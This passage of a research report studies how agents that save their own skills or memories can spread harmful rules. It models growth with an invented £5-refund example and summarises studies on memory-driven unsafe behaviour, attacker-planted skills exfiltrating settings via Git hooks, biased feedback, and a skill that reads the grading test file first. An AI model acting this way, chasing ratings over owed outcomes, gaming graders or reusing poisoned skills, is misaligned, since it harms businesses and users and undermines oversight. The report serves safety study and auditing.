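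The refund rule can be such a rule. Suppose the agent's reward is the customer's star rating. A narrow rule gives £5 to customers who ask for compensation after a three-day delay, and a wide rule gives £5 to anyone with a delivery complaint. Both rules predict a five-star rating, and customers give five stars every time. The wide rule costs the company money it does not owe, but the rating does not include that money, so XCS would treat the rules as equally accurate and tend to replace the narrow one with the wide one. A method that removes strong overgenerals when their failures lower the reward would therefore help the wide rule spread.

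If the score included a large enough deduction for each unjustified payment, the wide rule would earn five stars in some conversations and much less in others, so its prediction errors would rise and its fitness would fall. A small deduction might not have this effect, because XCS assigns the full accuracy of 1 to any rule whose error is below the tolerance ε₀. Suppose success earns 1,000 points and a rule loses 8 of them for harm in half of its firings. It would predict the average, 996, and be off by 4 each time. With a tolerance of 10, its accuracy would still be 1.

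Accuracy scoring has another weakness. Kovacs designed over-general rules that have high fitness in XCS but not in the strength-based version. These rules depend on rewards varying more in some states than in others. As an invented example, suppose action A earns exactly 120 in state 1 but either 0 or 200 in state 2, at random. A narrow rule for A in state 2 correctly predicts the average of 100 but is off by 100 each time. A wide rule covering both states predicts 110, and its average error is only 55. XCS would rate the wide rule as more accurate. If another action in state 2 reliably earned 105, the wide rule's prediction of 110 could lead the program to choose A, which averages only 100 there. Customer ratings are noisy, so an agent that scored its rules this way might make the same mistake.

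### A score that rises with use

Agents built on language models do not usually breed rules from strings of digits, but some do score what they have saved. Wang and colleagues needed such a system as a comparison for their own memory design. Wang and colleagues adapted the maintenance procedure from an earlier version of the system that Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoRefine*, and gave each saved skill the score

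score = success rate × log(1 + uses)

where the logarithm is the natural one. A "use" means that the program put the skill into the agent's prompt. This is close to a firing, though the agent may not have followed the skill. The logarithm serves a reasonable purpose, which is to avoid trusting a skill with only one or two uses behind it. But it continues to rise long after the evidence is adequate.

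| Uses | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.16 |
| 200 | 30% | 1.59 |
| 200 | 70% | 3.71 |

A rule that fails in 70% of 200 uses scores higher than one that succeeds in all three of its uses. If a rule with a 90% success rate over 10 uses were broadened enough to be used 200 times, its score would rise even if its success rate fell to 41%.

Some preference for the widely used rule is justified. Nine successes in ten could easily be luck, and the lower limit of a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 60%. For 140 successes in 200, the lower limit is 63%, so a cautious judge might also rank the widely used rule higher. The two methods disagree once the other rule has more evidence. With 45 successes in 50, its lower limit is 79%, well above 63%, but its AutoRefine-style score is 3.54, still below 3.71. The logarithm in that score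 keeps growing without limit as a rule is used more, while a confidence limit levels off near the true success rate.

The way the system assigns credit also helps wide rules. When an episode succeeds, every skill in the prompt (up to five) gets credit. A rule that appeared in 200 ordinary episodes would score 3.71 if the agent succeeded in 70% of them, even if the rule had contributed nothing or had lowered the success rate from 75%. The formula doesn't compare these episodes with similar ones in which the rule was absent.

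In this system, however, the score affects only deletion. After every second round of training, the program removes the lowest-scoring 20% of the skills that have at least three uses. It retrieves skills by their similarity to the task, whatever their scores, so a high score does not directly increase the triggering frequency, f. A high score still helps a wide rule indirectly, because the rule survives while the program deletes some of the narrower skills that would have matched a task more closely. The benchmark's own check also determines whether a task succeeded. If an agent graded itself and didn't count the harm, even the drop from 90% to 70% might not appear, in which case the wide rule would score 4.77.

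Wang and colleagues compared this system with a plain store of saved rules in six combinations of model and test. The system did better in one, the same in one and worse in four. These results don't isolate the effect of the score, because the researchers also changed how the agent retrieved and wrote skills, not only how it deleted them. They did not measure whether the surviving skills were broader. The formula shows that a working system can favour use over success, but it is still unknown how often this lets a harmful rule spread.

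### Reinforcement is not the same as advantage

In all these systems, using a rule makes it more likely to be used again. The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability, shows that such a loop does not always make a rule spread.

An urn holds 100 balls, one red and 99 blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If r of the n balls are red, the chance of drawing red is r/n, and the expected red share after the next draw is

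(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + ((n − r)/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

which is the share before the draw. Each red draw makes another red draw more likely, yet the average red share over many runs stays at 1%.

Individual runs drift away from 1% before they settle. From this starting point, the probability that the final red share exceeds s is (1 − s)⁹⁹. About 0.6% of runs end above 5%, while half end below 0.7%. Suppose a company runs 1,000 separate agents. Each starts with 100 records, one of which is an unjustified refund, and every new record copies an old one chosen at random. About six of the agents would eventually have unjustified refunds in more than 5% of their records. An investigator who looked only at those six would see that the share of unjustified refunds had grown more than fivefold, and might well blame the agents' reward even though it had no effect.

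Luck matters most when the store is small. With one red ball in ten at the start, the final share of red exceeds 20% in about 13% of runs. With one in 1,000, the chance of it ending above 5% is effectively zero. An agent's first few records can therefore have a lasting influence by chance, but in a large store, a rule that fires in 0.1% of episodes is very unlikely to reach 5% that way.

Red's average share grows only if red has an advantage. If every red draw adds two red balls and every blue draw adds one blue ball, red will eventually make up nearly the whole urn. Starting from one red ball in 100, red would reach half of the urn after about 15,000 draws, according to a rough calculation that ignores luck.

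A saved rule can have an advantage of this kind at three points in the loop.

- In reward, if the agent is more likely to save an episode in which the rule fired. Suppose the model that judges conversations approves 90% of those with a refund and 60% of those without. Refund conversations then enter the store 1.5 times as readily.
- In retrieval, if the program finds the rule's records more easily than others. A lesson about "delivery complaints" may match more conversations than one about "parcels over three days late".
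- In copying, if the agent follows the rule more reliably once it has retrieved it. Offering £5 is a simple instruction, and investigating a complaint is not.

These advantages multiply. If refund records are also retrieved 1.2 times as often and followed 1.1 times as reliably, the combined advantage is 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 2. None of the three would look alarming alone. A rule that the agent rates highly can still decline if it is retrieved less often. With a reward advantage of 1.5 and half the retrieval rate, the combined figure is 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

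A rising count of refund records shows only that the agent is still saving them. To show that these records have an advantage, an investigator would need to compare them with other records from the same conversations, or show that their share rises in most agents, not just a few.

### A model of growth with a ceiling

No rule can fire everywhere. A refund rule may spread to every kind of complaint, but it will hardly reach customers who only want to know the opening hours. Let K be this ceiling, the largest share of episodes in which the rule could fire, and let x = f/K be the portion of that range it has already reached. Suppose that over a month, records that lead to a refund multiply w times as fast as records that lead to something else. The new value of x is

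x′ = wx / (wx + 1 − x)

and dividing x′ by 1 − x′ gives

x′/(1 − x′) = w × x/(1 − x)

The odds x/(1 − x), which equal f/(K − f), are the number of episodes in which the rule fires divided by the number it could still reach. These odds are multiplied by w each month. When f is far below K, f is also multiplied by almost w. Near the ceiling K, growth slows because few episodes remain for the rule to reach.

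This illustration uses invented inputs. The starting value of f is 0.1%, the ceiling is 40%, and w = 2, so the odds double every month. The harm figures use the customer-service agent from the earlier example, with 10,000 conversations a week and a loss of £5 each time the rule fires.

| Month | f | Firings per week | Harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10 | £50 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 79 | £393 |
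| 6 | 5.5% | 553 | £2,765 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 2,248 | £11,240 |
| 12 | 36.4% | 3,645 | £18,225 |

The odds at the start are 0.1/39.9, or about 0.0025. After six months of doubling they are 0.16, so f is 40% × 0.16/1.16, or 5.5%. After twelve months they are 10.3, and f is about 36%. The rule reaches half its ceiling after about 8.6 months. An owner who reviewed the agent at three months would find the rule firing in fewer than one conversation in a hundred, even though its odds were doubling every month.

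The results depend heavily on w. If the odds double every two months, f is only 5.5% after a year. If w is 1, the model predicts no growth, as in the urn. The starting frequency matters less, since starting at 0.2% makes everything happen about a month earlier. The ceiling matters later. A rule that can apply to at most 2% of conversations will never cost this company more than £1,000 a week, however large its advantage.

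The doubling and the ceiling are not based on measurements, and both would probably change over time. As the agent saves more refunds, customers may learn to expect them and complain more, which could raise K. The advantage could also shrink when the rule reaches customers who care little about £5. Most importantly, change in the model is smooth, whereas an edit can widen a rule overnight, and some experiments with agents have found abrupt changes.

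### What makes a rule decline

A rule declines on average when w is below 1. If the refund rule's odds halved each month, f would fall from 0.1% to 0.0016% in six months, or about one refund every six weeks. Retirement, competing rules and visible costs can each lower w.

Retirement works if it continues. With w = 2, the agent's owner would have to remove more than half of the refund records every month, and none of the others, to turn growth into decline. A single clean-up only delays the growth. If the owner finds the problem at six months and deletes enough refund records to cut f from 5.5% to 0.5%, and nothing else changes, f returns to 5.5% in a little under four months. Deleting only the written rule may achieve even less, because error reproduction can bring the fault back from old transcripts.

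Some systems automatically delete rules that fall out of use. Holland and Reitman's program halved a rule's age each time the rule acted and deleted old rules, so a rule that seldom acted was likely to disappear. This could remove a harmful rule while it was still rare. Once the rule was common, however, frequent use would protect it, and the program would be more likely to delete the narrow, correct rules that could have replaced it. Bull explains that this is why the original program preferred wide rules.

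Competing rules reduce w when they score better in the same situations. In the refund example, the agent might save a conversation in which it replaced a dented box and the customer was even happier. When another customer complains about a dented box, the agent would then be more likely to retrieve the replacement than the refund. But the agent has to try the alternative at least once, which it may never do if it always repeats its best-scoring rule.

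Wang and colleagues address a similar difficulty in their own system, which chooses among four ways of using past records. To each option's average reward on similar tasks, they add a bonus of

c × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of similar past tasks the system looks up, n is the number of those in which it used this option, and c sets the size of the bonus. With N = 10 and c = 0.5, the bonus is 0.54 for an option with two uses and 0.38 for one with four. The bonus falls with use, while the AutoRefine-style score rises with it. Applied to saved rules, such a bonus would give rarely used alternatives a chance to show that they were better. It wouldn't help if the reward left out the harm, because the agent would try the alternative, see a lower rating and go back to the refund.

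A harmful rule earns less reward when the agent's score includes the rule's costs. Suppose customers rate conversations with an unjustified refund 4.8 out of 5 on average, and similar conversations without one 4.2. If the score deducts more than 0.12 points for each pound the agent pays out without cause, a £5 refund loses more than the 0.6 points it gains. The deduction may need to be larger, because advantages in retrieval and copying might still keep w above 1 for a time.

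There is some direct evidence that penalizing an action in the reward changes how often an agent takes it. Wang and colleagues' system deducts 0.05 from the reward whenever the agent makes an extra call to the language model to write guidance for a task, so a success with guidance scores 0.95 and a success without it scores 1. The agent chose to write guidance more often when they removed the deduction, and less often when they raised it to 0.2 or 0.5. Of the values they tried, 0.05 gave the highest success rate, so a heavy penalty also suppressed guidance that would have helped.

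The same could happen with refunds. Deducting from the score for every pound refunded would discourage the agent from paying refunds the company owes as well as those it doesn't. To deduct only for refunds that weren't owed, a person or another program has to check whether each customer was entitled to the money. A customer's rating at the end of a conversation doesn't include that information.

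## What have experiments found in agents that learn from their own experience?

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 together give good evidence that saved experience can make an agent behave worse, and that agents apply harmful procedures in tasks unlike the ones that produced them. They give much less evidence that the score an agent gives its own work is the cause. Each study covers only part of a full test, in which an agent would do ordinary work for months, saving its own rules and grading itself, while researchers measured how often each rule was triggered and how much harm it did. The longest run lasted about 800 steps, and none of the studies tracked how often a given rule was triggered over time.

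### Ordinary work can make an agent less careful

Shao and colleagues tested an agent that fixes software, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on a standard set of real bugs and summarised its attempts as strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining 25%.

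The strategies came from fixing bugs, so a fall this large is surprising. But the experiment doesn't show which strategy caused it, or whether any single one did. The agent also had more text to read after saving the strategies, and long prompts can make models less reliable whatever they contain.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect more widely and checked whether prompt length could explain it. They gave seven models harmless tasks, browsing websites or doing chores in a simulated household, and let each agent build a memory from them. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how many they carried out. The agents retrieved three memories at each step.

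When the researchers built the memory in advance and froze it, every model carried out harmful requests more often on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browsing tasks, the increases ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14 for two of the Qwen models. On the web tasks from another test, Agent-SafetyBench, they ranged from 1.8 to 6.7 points, and the smallest may be noise.

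In a second set-up, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. For five models, the researchers also replaced the retrieved memories with extra description in the system's instructions, which kept the prompt the same length. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests each agent carried out.

| Model | Web: no memory | Web: memory | Web: padding | Household: no memory | Household: memory | Household: padding |
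|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Padding changed the rates little, so the content of the memories accounts for most of the rise. The researchers also used Qwen3-32B's attention and gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced its response. The retrieved memory kept its influence through the model's deeper layers, while the padding's faded.

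To find out what the memories were doing, Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They sorted these by cause:

- Sensitive execution, in which the memory described an action that was harmless where the agent learned it but dangerous in the new setting, such as lighting something in a home.
- Standard execution, in which the memory held a generic routine, such as opening a container and placing an object inside.
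- Format recovery, in which the memory showed the agent how to write a valid command, so the agent could now finish a harmful task that it had previously bungled.

Format recovery accounted for at most 17% of the cases on BrowserART and 18% to 39% on the household test, depending on the model. In those cases the agent had become more competent rather than less careful, so part of the rise in the household figures has little to do with bad rules. Sensitive execution is the category closest to an over-general rule.

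Much of the damage seems to have come from the combined effect of many memories. When the researchers had GPT-4o retrieve more memories, it gave unsafe responses more often, although each memory was harmless. They attribute this to the memories all showing an agent completing a task and none showing an agent declining one. The refund agent could develop the same problem even if it had saved only refunds that customers were owed. A long list of successful payments might make it more likely to pay the next customer, and an auditor would find no bad rule to delete.

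Zhao and colleagues then mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what the agents saved from them. The GPT-4o agent became steadily less safe when it saved harmful actions that had succeeded. Saving refusals prevented most of this decline, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks because it had begun to refuse when it shouldn't.

These experiments compare agents with and without memory. They show that experience from one kind of task changes behaviour in another, but they do not isolate the effect of the score used to select what the agent kept.

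### Shortcuts that scored well before

Shao and colleagues looked at scores more directly. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the patient had been shot, and Gemini-2.5-Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, following what had earned good feedback from earlier patients.

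GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro all acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of the cases. Of the seven models tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro did worst and GPT-5 did best. When the researchers removed the history, none of the seven gave an unsafe response, so the history very likely caused the difference.

So agents will apply a high-scoring action where it is plainly wrong, as the refund worry assumes. But the researchers wrote the histories themselves and put them straight into the prompt, so they tested how an agent uses a misleading record, not whether it would have saved that record or retrieved it at that moment. Every case also contained a tempting wrong answer, so the results can't show how often such temptations arise in ordinary work.

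When the researchers then told the agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A similar instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Part of the problem is evidently that agents defer to their memories too readily, and such instructions correct only some of it.

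In another experiment, the agents wrote the procedures themselves. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent might create a reusable tool while doing it, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second task involved similar work in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file path crafted to write outside the chosen folder. A judge model rated the agent's conduct on the second task unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average.

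In about half of those unsafe cases (34.5% of the total), the tool was faulty. In the rest (31%), the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks that the new situation needed. The worry about refunds is mostly about this second kind of error. The researchers also built an example of it by hand, in which an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify a patient.

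These rates don't show how many of the failures reuse caused. An agent that started the second task afresh might also have skipped the checks, and the 65.5% includes any such failures.

### Following a harmful skill from one task to the next

A harmful skill does damage only if the agent writes it, retrieves it later and follows it. A single failure rate at the end of an experiment doesn't show which of these steps happened and which didn't. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the three steps separately, calling them the authoring, retrieval and execution gates.

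In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when someone saves code. The hook sends the project's private settings file to an outside address, and the user tells the agent to make this the standard convention. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. Much later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project. The agent retrieves the skill and writes a hook that also sends out the settings file. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

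Mao and colleagues built 525 tasks in 25 sequences of 21. (The paper calls each sequence an episode.) Every sequence runs as follows:

1. The agent does three malicious tasks, then updates its skill library.
2. It does three related but harmless tasks, then updates the library again.
3. It repeats both stages twice more, for a total of 18 tasks and six updates.
4. The researchers freeze the library, clear everything else and give the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. These use tools or file types that did not appear earlier.

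Each task began with an empty workspace and a new conversation, so only the library could carry anything from one task to the next. The researchers saved a copy of the library at each stage and recorded which skills the agent retrieved. One model scored how unsafe each skill was from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe, and another model judged whether the agent had done harm.

An attacker planted the unsafe experience and wrote nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence, but not the harmless tasks or the skills themselves. The study therefore shows what happens to a harmful procedure after an agent has carried it out successfully. It doesn't show an agent going wrong during ordinary work.

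The researchers tested four agents, Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. They combined each agent with five methods for writing skills and also tested Hermes with its own built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. The last count was 14 when scored with a second judge model, which agreed with the majority of human reviewers on about 94% of a sample.

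The 15 combinations, each tested on 75 tasks in new sessions, differed greatly. Claude Code did harm in 23 tasks with a method called EvoSkill. OpenClaw did harm in 2 with another method, SkillsVote, and in 1 with no saved skills. The average over the 21 combinations was 13.1%.

When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, that average fell to 1.5%. This low figure is more relevant to an agent that nobody is attacking. But we can't use it to predict what the refund agent would do either, because the replacement tasks gave the agent nothing harmful to copy, while the refund agent's early conversations contain a small harm that looks like good service.

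Mao and colleagues describe three routes by which a harmful procedure reaches a harmless task. The refund versions are invented.

- In label-conditioned reuse, an unsafe procedure sits under a useful name, and the agent picks it up when a later task needs what the name describes. A skill called "handle delivery complaint" might include an automatic £5, which the agent then pays to a customer who only wanted a new delivery date.
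- In dual-use boundary loss, two tasks need the same automation but differ in what data it may use or what it has permission to do. The skill preserves the automation and loses the limit. A procedure for refunding the price of a lost parcel might drop the requirement that the parcel be lost.
- In compositional spillover, the agent saves a whole chain of steps, such as collecting, processing and sending data, and later runs all of it when the task needs only a part. A customer who asks where a parcel is might set off a chain that finds the order, checks for a delay and pays a refund.

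An automated search found these patterns by trying pairs of tasks and keeping the ones where the failure occurred, so the rates come from situations selected because agents go wrong in them. In those situations, some of the harm came before the new session. While still learning, agents using EvoSkill did harm in 21% to 26% of the related harmless tasks, according to the second judge.

To estimate how far each unsafe skill could spread, the researchers also had a model read it and score from 1 to 5 how far the unsafe step reached beyond the task it came from. They call this "unsafe generalization". Most combinations of agent and method averaged about 3. OpenClaw with a method called SkillOpt had the highest average, 4.88, but the agent never retrieved those skills in the new session and they did no harm there.

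A skill can thus have a very high generalization score and a triggering frequency of zero. The score, like the labels Zhang and colleagues used, measures a skill's wording rather than its use. The retrieval records are therefore better evidence of a skill's reach in this study.

An owner who checked only whether tasks were completed might well have kept the harmful libraries. In 15 of the 21 combinations, saving skills raised the share of harmless tasks that agents completed. In 12 of the 15 combinations where the agent did harm in the new session, it also completed more of the new tasks than it did without saved skills. Mao and colleagues did not set out to test whether the agent's score caused the harm, but a score based on completed tasks would have favoured many of these libraries. They also propose a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent writes and retrieves them.

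### Wrong skills without an attacker

Agents also write bad skills unprompted. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a separate team despite the shared surnames) gave 11 models 166 office-style tasks, such as repairing spreadsheets and extracting data from scanned invoices. The tasks were grouped into 20 families of eight or nine, and the tasks in each family shared a basic workflow. A model began each family with no skills. After each task, it saw a record of its work and a description of anything an automatic checker had found missing or wrong, and it could then add, edit or delete skills.

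The effect of skills varied widely across the 11 models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, completing 104 tasks without skills and 118 with them. Four models did worse with skills, and GPT 5.3 Codex lost the most, falling from 87 tasks to 77. The researchers read the records and report that once a model saved an incorrect skill, it often repeated the same mistake in later tasks, but they don't give a count. They also conclude that models differ more in how well they notice and repair bad skills than in how well they write skills.

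Some of the usage figures are close to a measure of triggering frequency. GPT 5.3 Codex produced an average of 1.1 skills per family and read or used a saved skill in 141 tasks. The first task in each family had no saved skills to draw on, so a skill could have been triggered in at most 146 tasks. In effect, each family had one skill, which was triggered in about 97% of the tasks where it was available. High use is intended because the tasks in a family share a workflow, but a mistake in that one skill could affect nearly all of them.

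Claude Opus 4.6 also produced about one skill per family, but used those skills in only 76 tasks. Perhaps it was better at recognising when a skill applied. Comparing two models isn't enough to establish that, and the ten tasks that GPT 5.3 Codex lost could be partly due to chance.

*SkillFlow* also gives a reason to doubt that scores are the main cause of broad rules. It instructs the model to generalise from what happened when writing a skill, to list the situations that should trigger the skill, and to update an existing skill instead of creating a similar one. A model that followed these instructions would write broader rules whatever score it received.

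A score can still shape the content of a rule. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 built a skill for filling workbooks with formulas. The skill's first step is to find and read the test file that will grade the work, with a warning never to skip it. This is useful advice inside the benchmark, and the researchers don't present it as harmful. But an agent that kept the habit in a real office would be working to satisfy the check and not the person who needed the spreadsheet, much as the refund agent works for its ratings.

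These experiments used an external checker, which was usually stricter than an agent's assessment of its own work. Wrong skills still survived, even though the model received a description of its errors after every task. An agent that graded its own work and missed an error would have less reason to fix it.

### What biased feedback adds

Researchers have to change only the score to show that a favourable score makes an agent repeat a harmful action. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *MemEvoBench*. They gave nine models a memory that mixed correct entries with misleading ones, then asked for advice on subjects such as health, money, privacy and customer service. In one privacy example, a user who regularly gives an address to delivery services asks whether to give it to a stranger collecting a used laptop, and the assistant raises no objection.

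Each test had three rounds of related but different questions, and the program saved the model's answer after each round. In one version, another model played a biased user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, and the program saved that feedback too. Each figure is the percentage of 108 tests in which the model gave unsafe advice. The averages come from adding up the published results for all nine models.

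| Model | Round 1, no feedback | Round 1, biased feedback | Round 3, no feedback | Round 3, biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.0 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
| Average of nine models | 76.2 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 85.5 |

The two versions gave unsafe advice equally often in round 1 because the models had not yet received any feedback. By round 3, all nine models gave unsafe advice more often with biased feedback than without it. Among the five studies, this is the best evidence that praising a harmful action leads to more of it.

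Comparing versions is more reliable than comparing rounds, because the later questions seem to be harder. Without memory, the model Qwen3-32B gave unsafe advice in 50.5% of first-round tests and 66.7% of third-round tests, so accumulated memory can't explain that increase.

The experiment covers only part of what a score does in a real agent. The program saved every answer, however the biased user rated it, so the feedback could change only how readily the model followed what it read from memory. In terms of the growth model, Xie and colleagues measured an advantage in copying but not in saving. An agent that also discarded poorly rated conversations might drift faster.

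The feedback came from a simulated user whom the researchers had told to favour the wrong answers, not from a reward the agent assigned itself. An agent that graded itself might be less biased, or biased in some other way. The refund agent falls between these two cases, since its customers really do prefer the refund but nobody has told them to mislead it.

The effect of feedback was also less consistent in other tests. With A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system, biased feedback raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's third-round rate from 56.5% to 71.4% but left Qwen3-32B's roughly unchanged, at 88.5% against 89.8%. In another 83 tasks that required tools, failure rates were high with or without memory. Qwen3-32B failed 89.2% of them in round 3 in both conditions, so memory can't explain those failures.

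Xie and colleagues also gave the models a way to correct their memories and a web search to check facts. In the advice tests with biased feedback, this cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's third-round rate from 80% to 30%, while safety instructions alone cut it only to 66%. The model could evidently recognise much of the bad advice once it had a reason to check. The refund agent, however, could not use a web search to find out whether a customer was owed £5.

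### How quickly the behaviour changed

Shao and colleagues ran the simulation that most resembles the refund example. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and remembered its actions and their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

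If that account is right, a single conversation changed how the agent responded in many others. The earlier model of smooth growth would not have predicted this, and an owner watching for a gradual rise would have had no warning.

But with only ten requests, the test could have missed an earlier, gradual decline. An agent that gives no unsafe answers in ten tries could still have a true rate of unsafe answers as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The experiment was also a single run with one model. Its ratings came from simulated users, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an agent grading itself.

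When Zhao and colleagues tested their agents every 20 steps, unsafe behaviour rose sharply at the start and then levelled off. It did not return to its original level in any model. In longer runs of about 800 steps, they report that safety declined further.

Mao and colleagues varied the number of malicious tasks for two combinations of agent and method. Harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three, then only to 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% they found when all 21 combinations learned from harmless tasks, so the size of the first jump is uncertain. They also found that malicious tasks led to harm in 40.7% of the related harmless tasks when placed early in the sequence, compared with 19.8% when placed late. An unsafe skill saved early can be used in more later tasks, so its total harm can grow even if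 its scope never widens.

These quick changes don't mean that a rule would quickly become common in a working product, because the researchers chose test requests on which the agent could go wrong. A rate of 78% therefore means 78% of risky requests. If one conversation in a thousand included such a request, the agent would give unsafe advice in 0.078% of all conversations. To estimate f, an owner would also need to know how often risky requests arise, which can't be learned from a test that contains only risky requests.

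The table sets the experiments against the parts of the worry they could have tested.

| Experiment | Origin of the saved experience | Where the harm or error appeared | Did researchers vary the feedback? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | The agent's own bug fixes | Requests for harmful code | No | 3 rounds |
| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | Histories written by researchers | New requests where the old action was wrong | No | 1 request |
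| Shao and colleagues, simulation | The agent's talks with simulated users | Other service requests | No | 100 rounds |
| Zhao and colleagues | The agent's own harmless tasks | Harmful requests | No | About 800 steps |
| Mao and colleagues | An attacker's tasks mixed with harmless ones | Harmless tasks with new tools or file types | No | 21 tasks |
| *SkillFlow* | The agent's own tasks | Later tasks in the same family | No | 8 or 9 tasks |
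| Xie and colleagues | Planted memories plus the agent's answers | Related questions | Yes, with a biased user | 3 rounds |

The experiments that showed the clearest transfer to new situations mostly used planted experience or openly harmful requests. The experiment that varied the feedback lasted three rounds. Shao and colleagues' simulation combines a record the agent made itself, a mild harm and a change over time, but it is the smallest of the experiments, with ten test requests at each point.

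Few of the other harms resemble a £5 refund. Developers train models to refuse to write malicious code or send out private files, and a reviewer would recognise either at once. These experiments can't show whether a mild harm that looks like courtesy would spread more easily, because neither the model nor its owner has a strong reason to stop it, or less easily, because nobody would be trying to spread it.

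The findings on harm also may not apply to newer models. Most of the models in those studies date from 2025, apart from the MiniMax model that Mao and colleagues used. *SkillFlow* included 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, but it measured task completion, not harm. Newer models may be better at detecting when a saved rule doesn't fit, or they may follow their records more closely.

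## Why does an audit of harm per episode notice so late?

Suppose nobody at the company knows about the refund agent's rule, and a reviewer reads a random 500 of the roughly 43,000 conversations the agent handles each month. While the triggering frequency, f, is 0.1%, the reviewer can expect 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 firings a month, and in about 61% of months the sample will contain none. The review will therefore usually miss the rule while it is rare, which is when it is easiest to remove. Once f reaches 20%, the reviewer can expect 100 firings a month and could hardly miss the rule.

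### What a clean sample proves

If a rule fires in a share p of all episodes, the chance that n random episodes contain no firing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean sample, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were then reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

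After 1,000 episodes with no firing, the limit is 0.3%, so the refund rule could still be firing 30 times a week, three times its actual starting rate. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 episodes with no firing. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every unjustified refund in the sample, which may require checking the delivery date and the company's policy for each conversation.

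### Detecting the rule through average cost

An auditor who can't judge individual refunds could check whether the agent has become more expensive overall. Suppose the company knows exactly what the average conversation cost before the rule appeared, including refunds, replacements and postage. The cost per conversation has a standard deviation, σ, of £20 (an invented figure, like the others in this example). The rule raises the average by f × £5, so when f is 0.1%, the auditor has to detect a rise of half a penny.

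The average harm in any sample of conversations will differ slightly from the long-run average by chance. The auditor therefore needs a cut-off for raising an alarm, and any cut-off can lead to a false alarm or miss a real increase in harm.

- The auditor may raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The significance level is the chance of this, and 5% is a common choice.
- The auditor may raise no alarm when costs really have risen. Power is the chance of avoiding this mistake, so a test with 80% power misses one real rise in five.

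*Product and Process Comparisons*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency NIST, explains that people choose a test's significance level, which limits the chance of a false alarm. The chance of missing a change depends on that level and on the size of the change. For a given sample, a small change is harder to detect than a large one, and a stricter limit on false alarms makes it harder still.

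The sample needed follows in four steps. Let Δ be the rise in average cost and n the number of conversations.

1. The average of n independent conversations varies by luck with a standard error of σ/√n.
2. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor raises an alarm if the sample average is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below the known baseline.
3. If costs have risen by Δ, sample averages cluster around a point Δ above the baseline. For 80% of them to pass the upper cut-off, the cut-off must lie 0.84 standard errors below that point.
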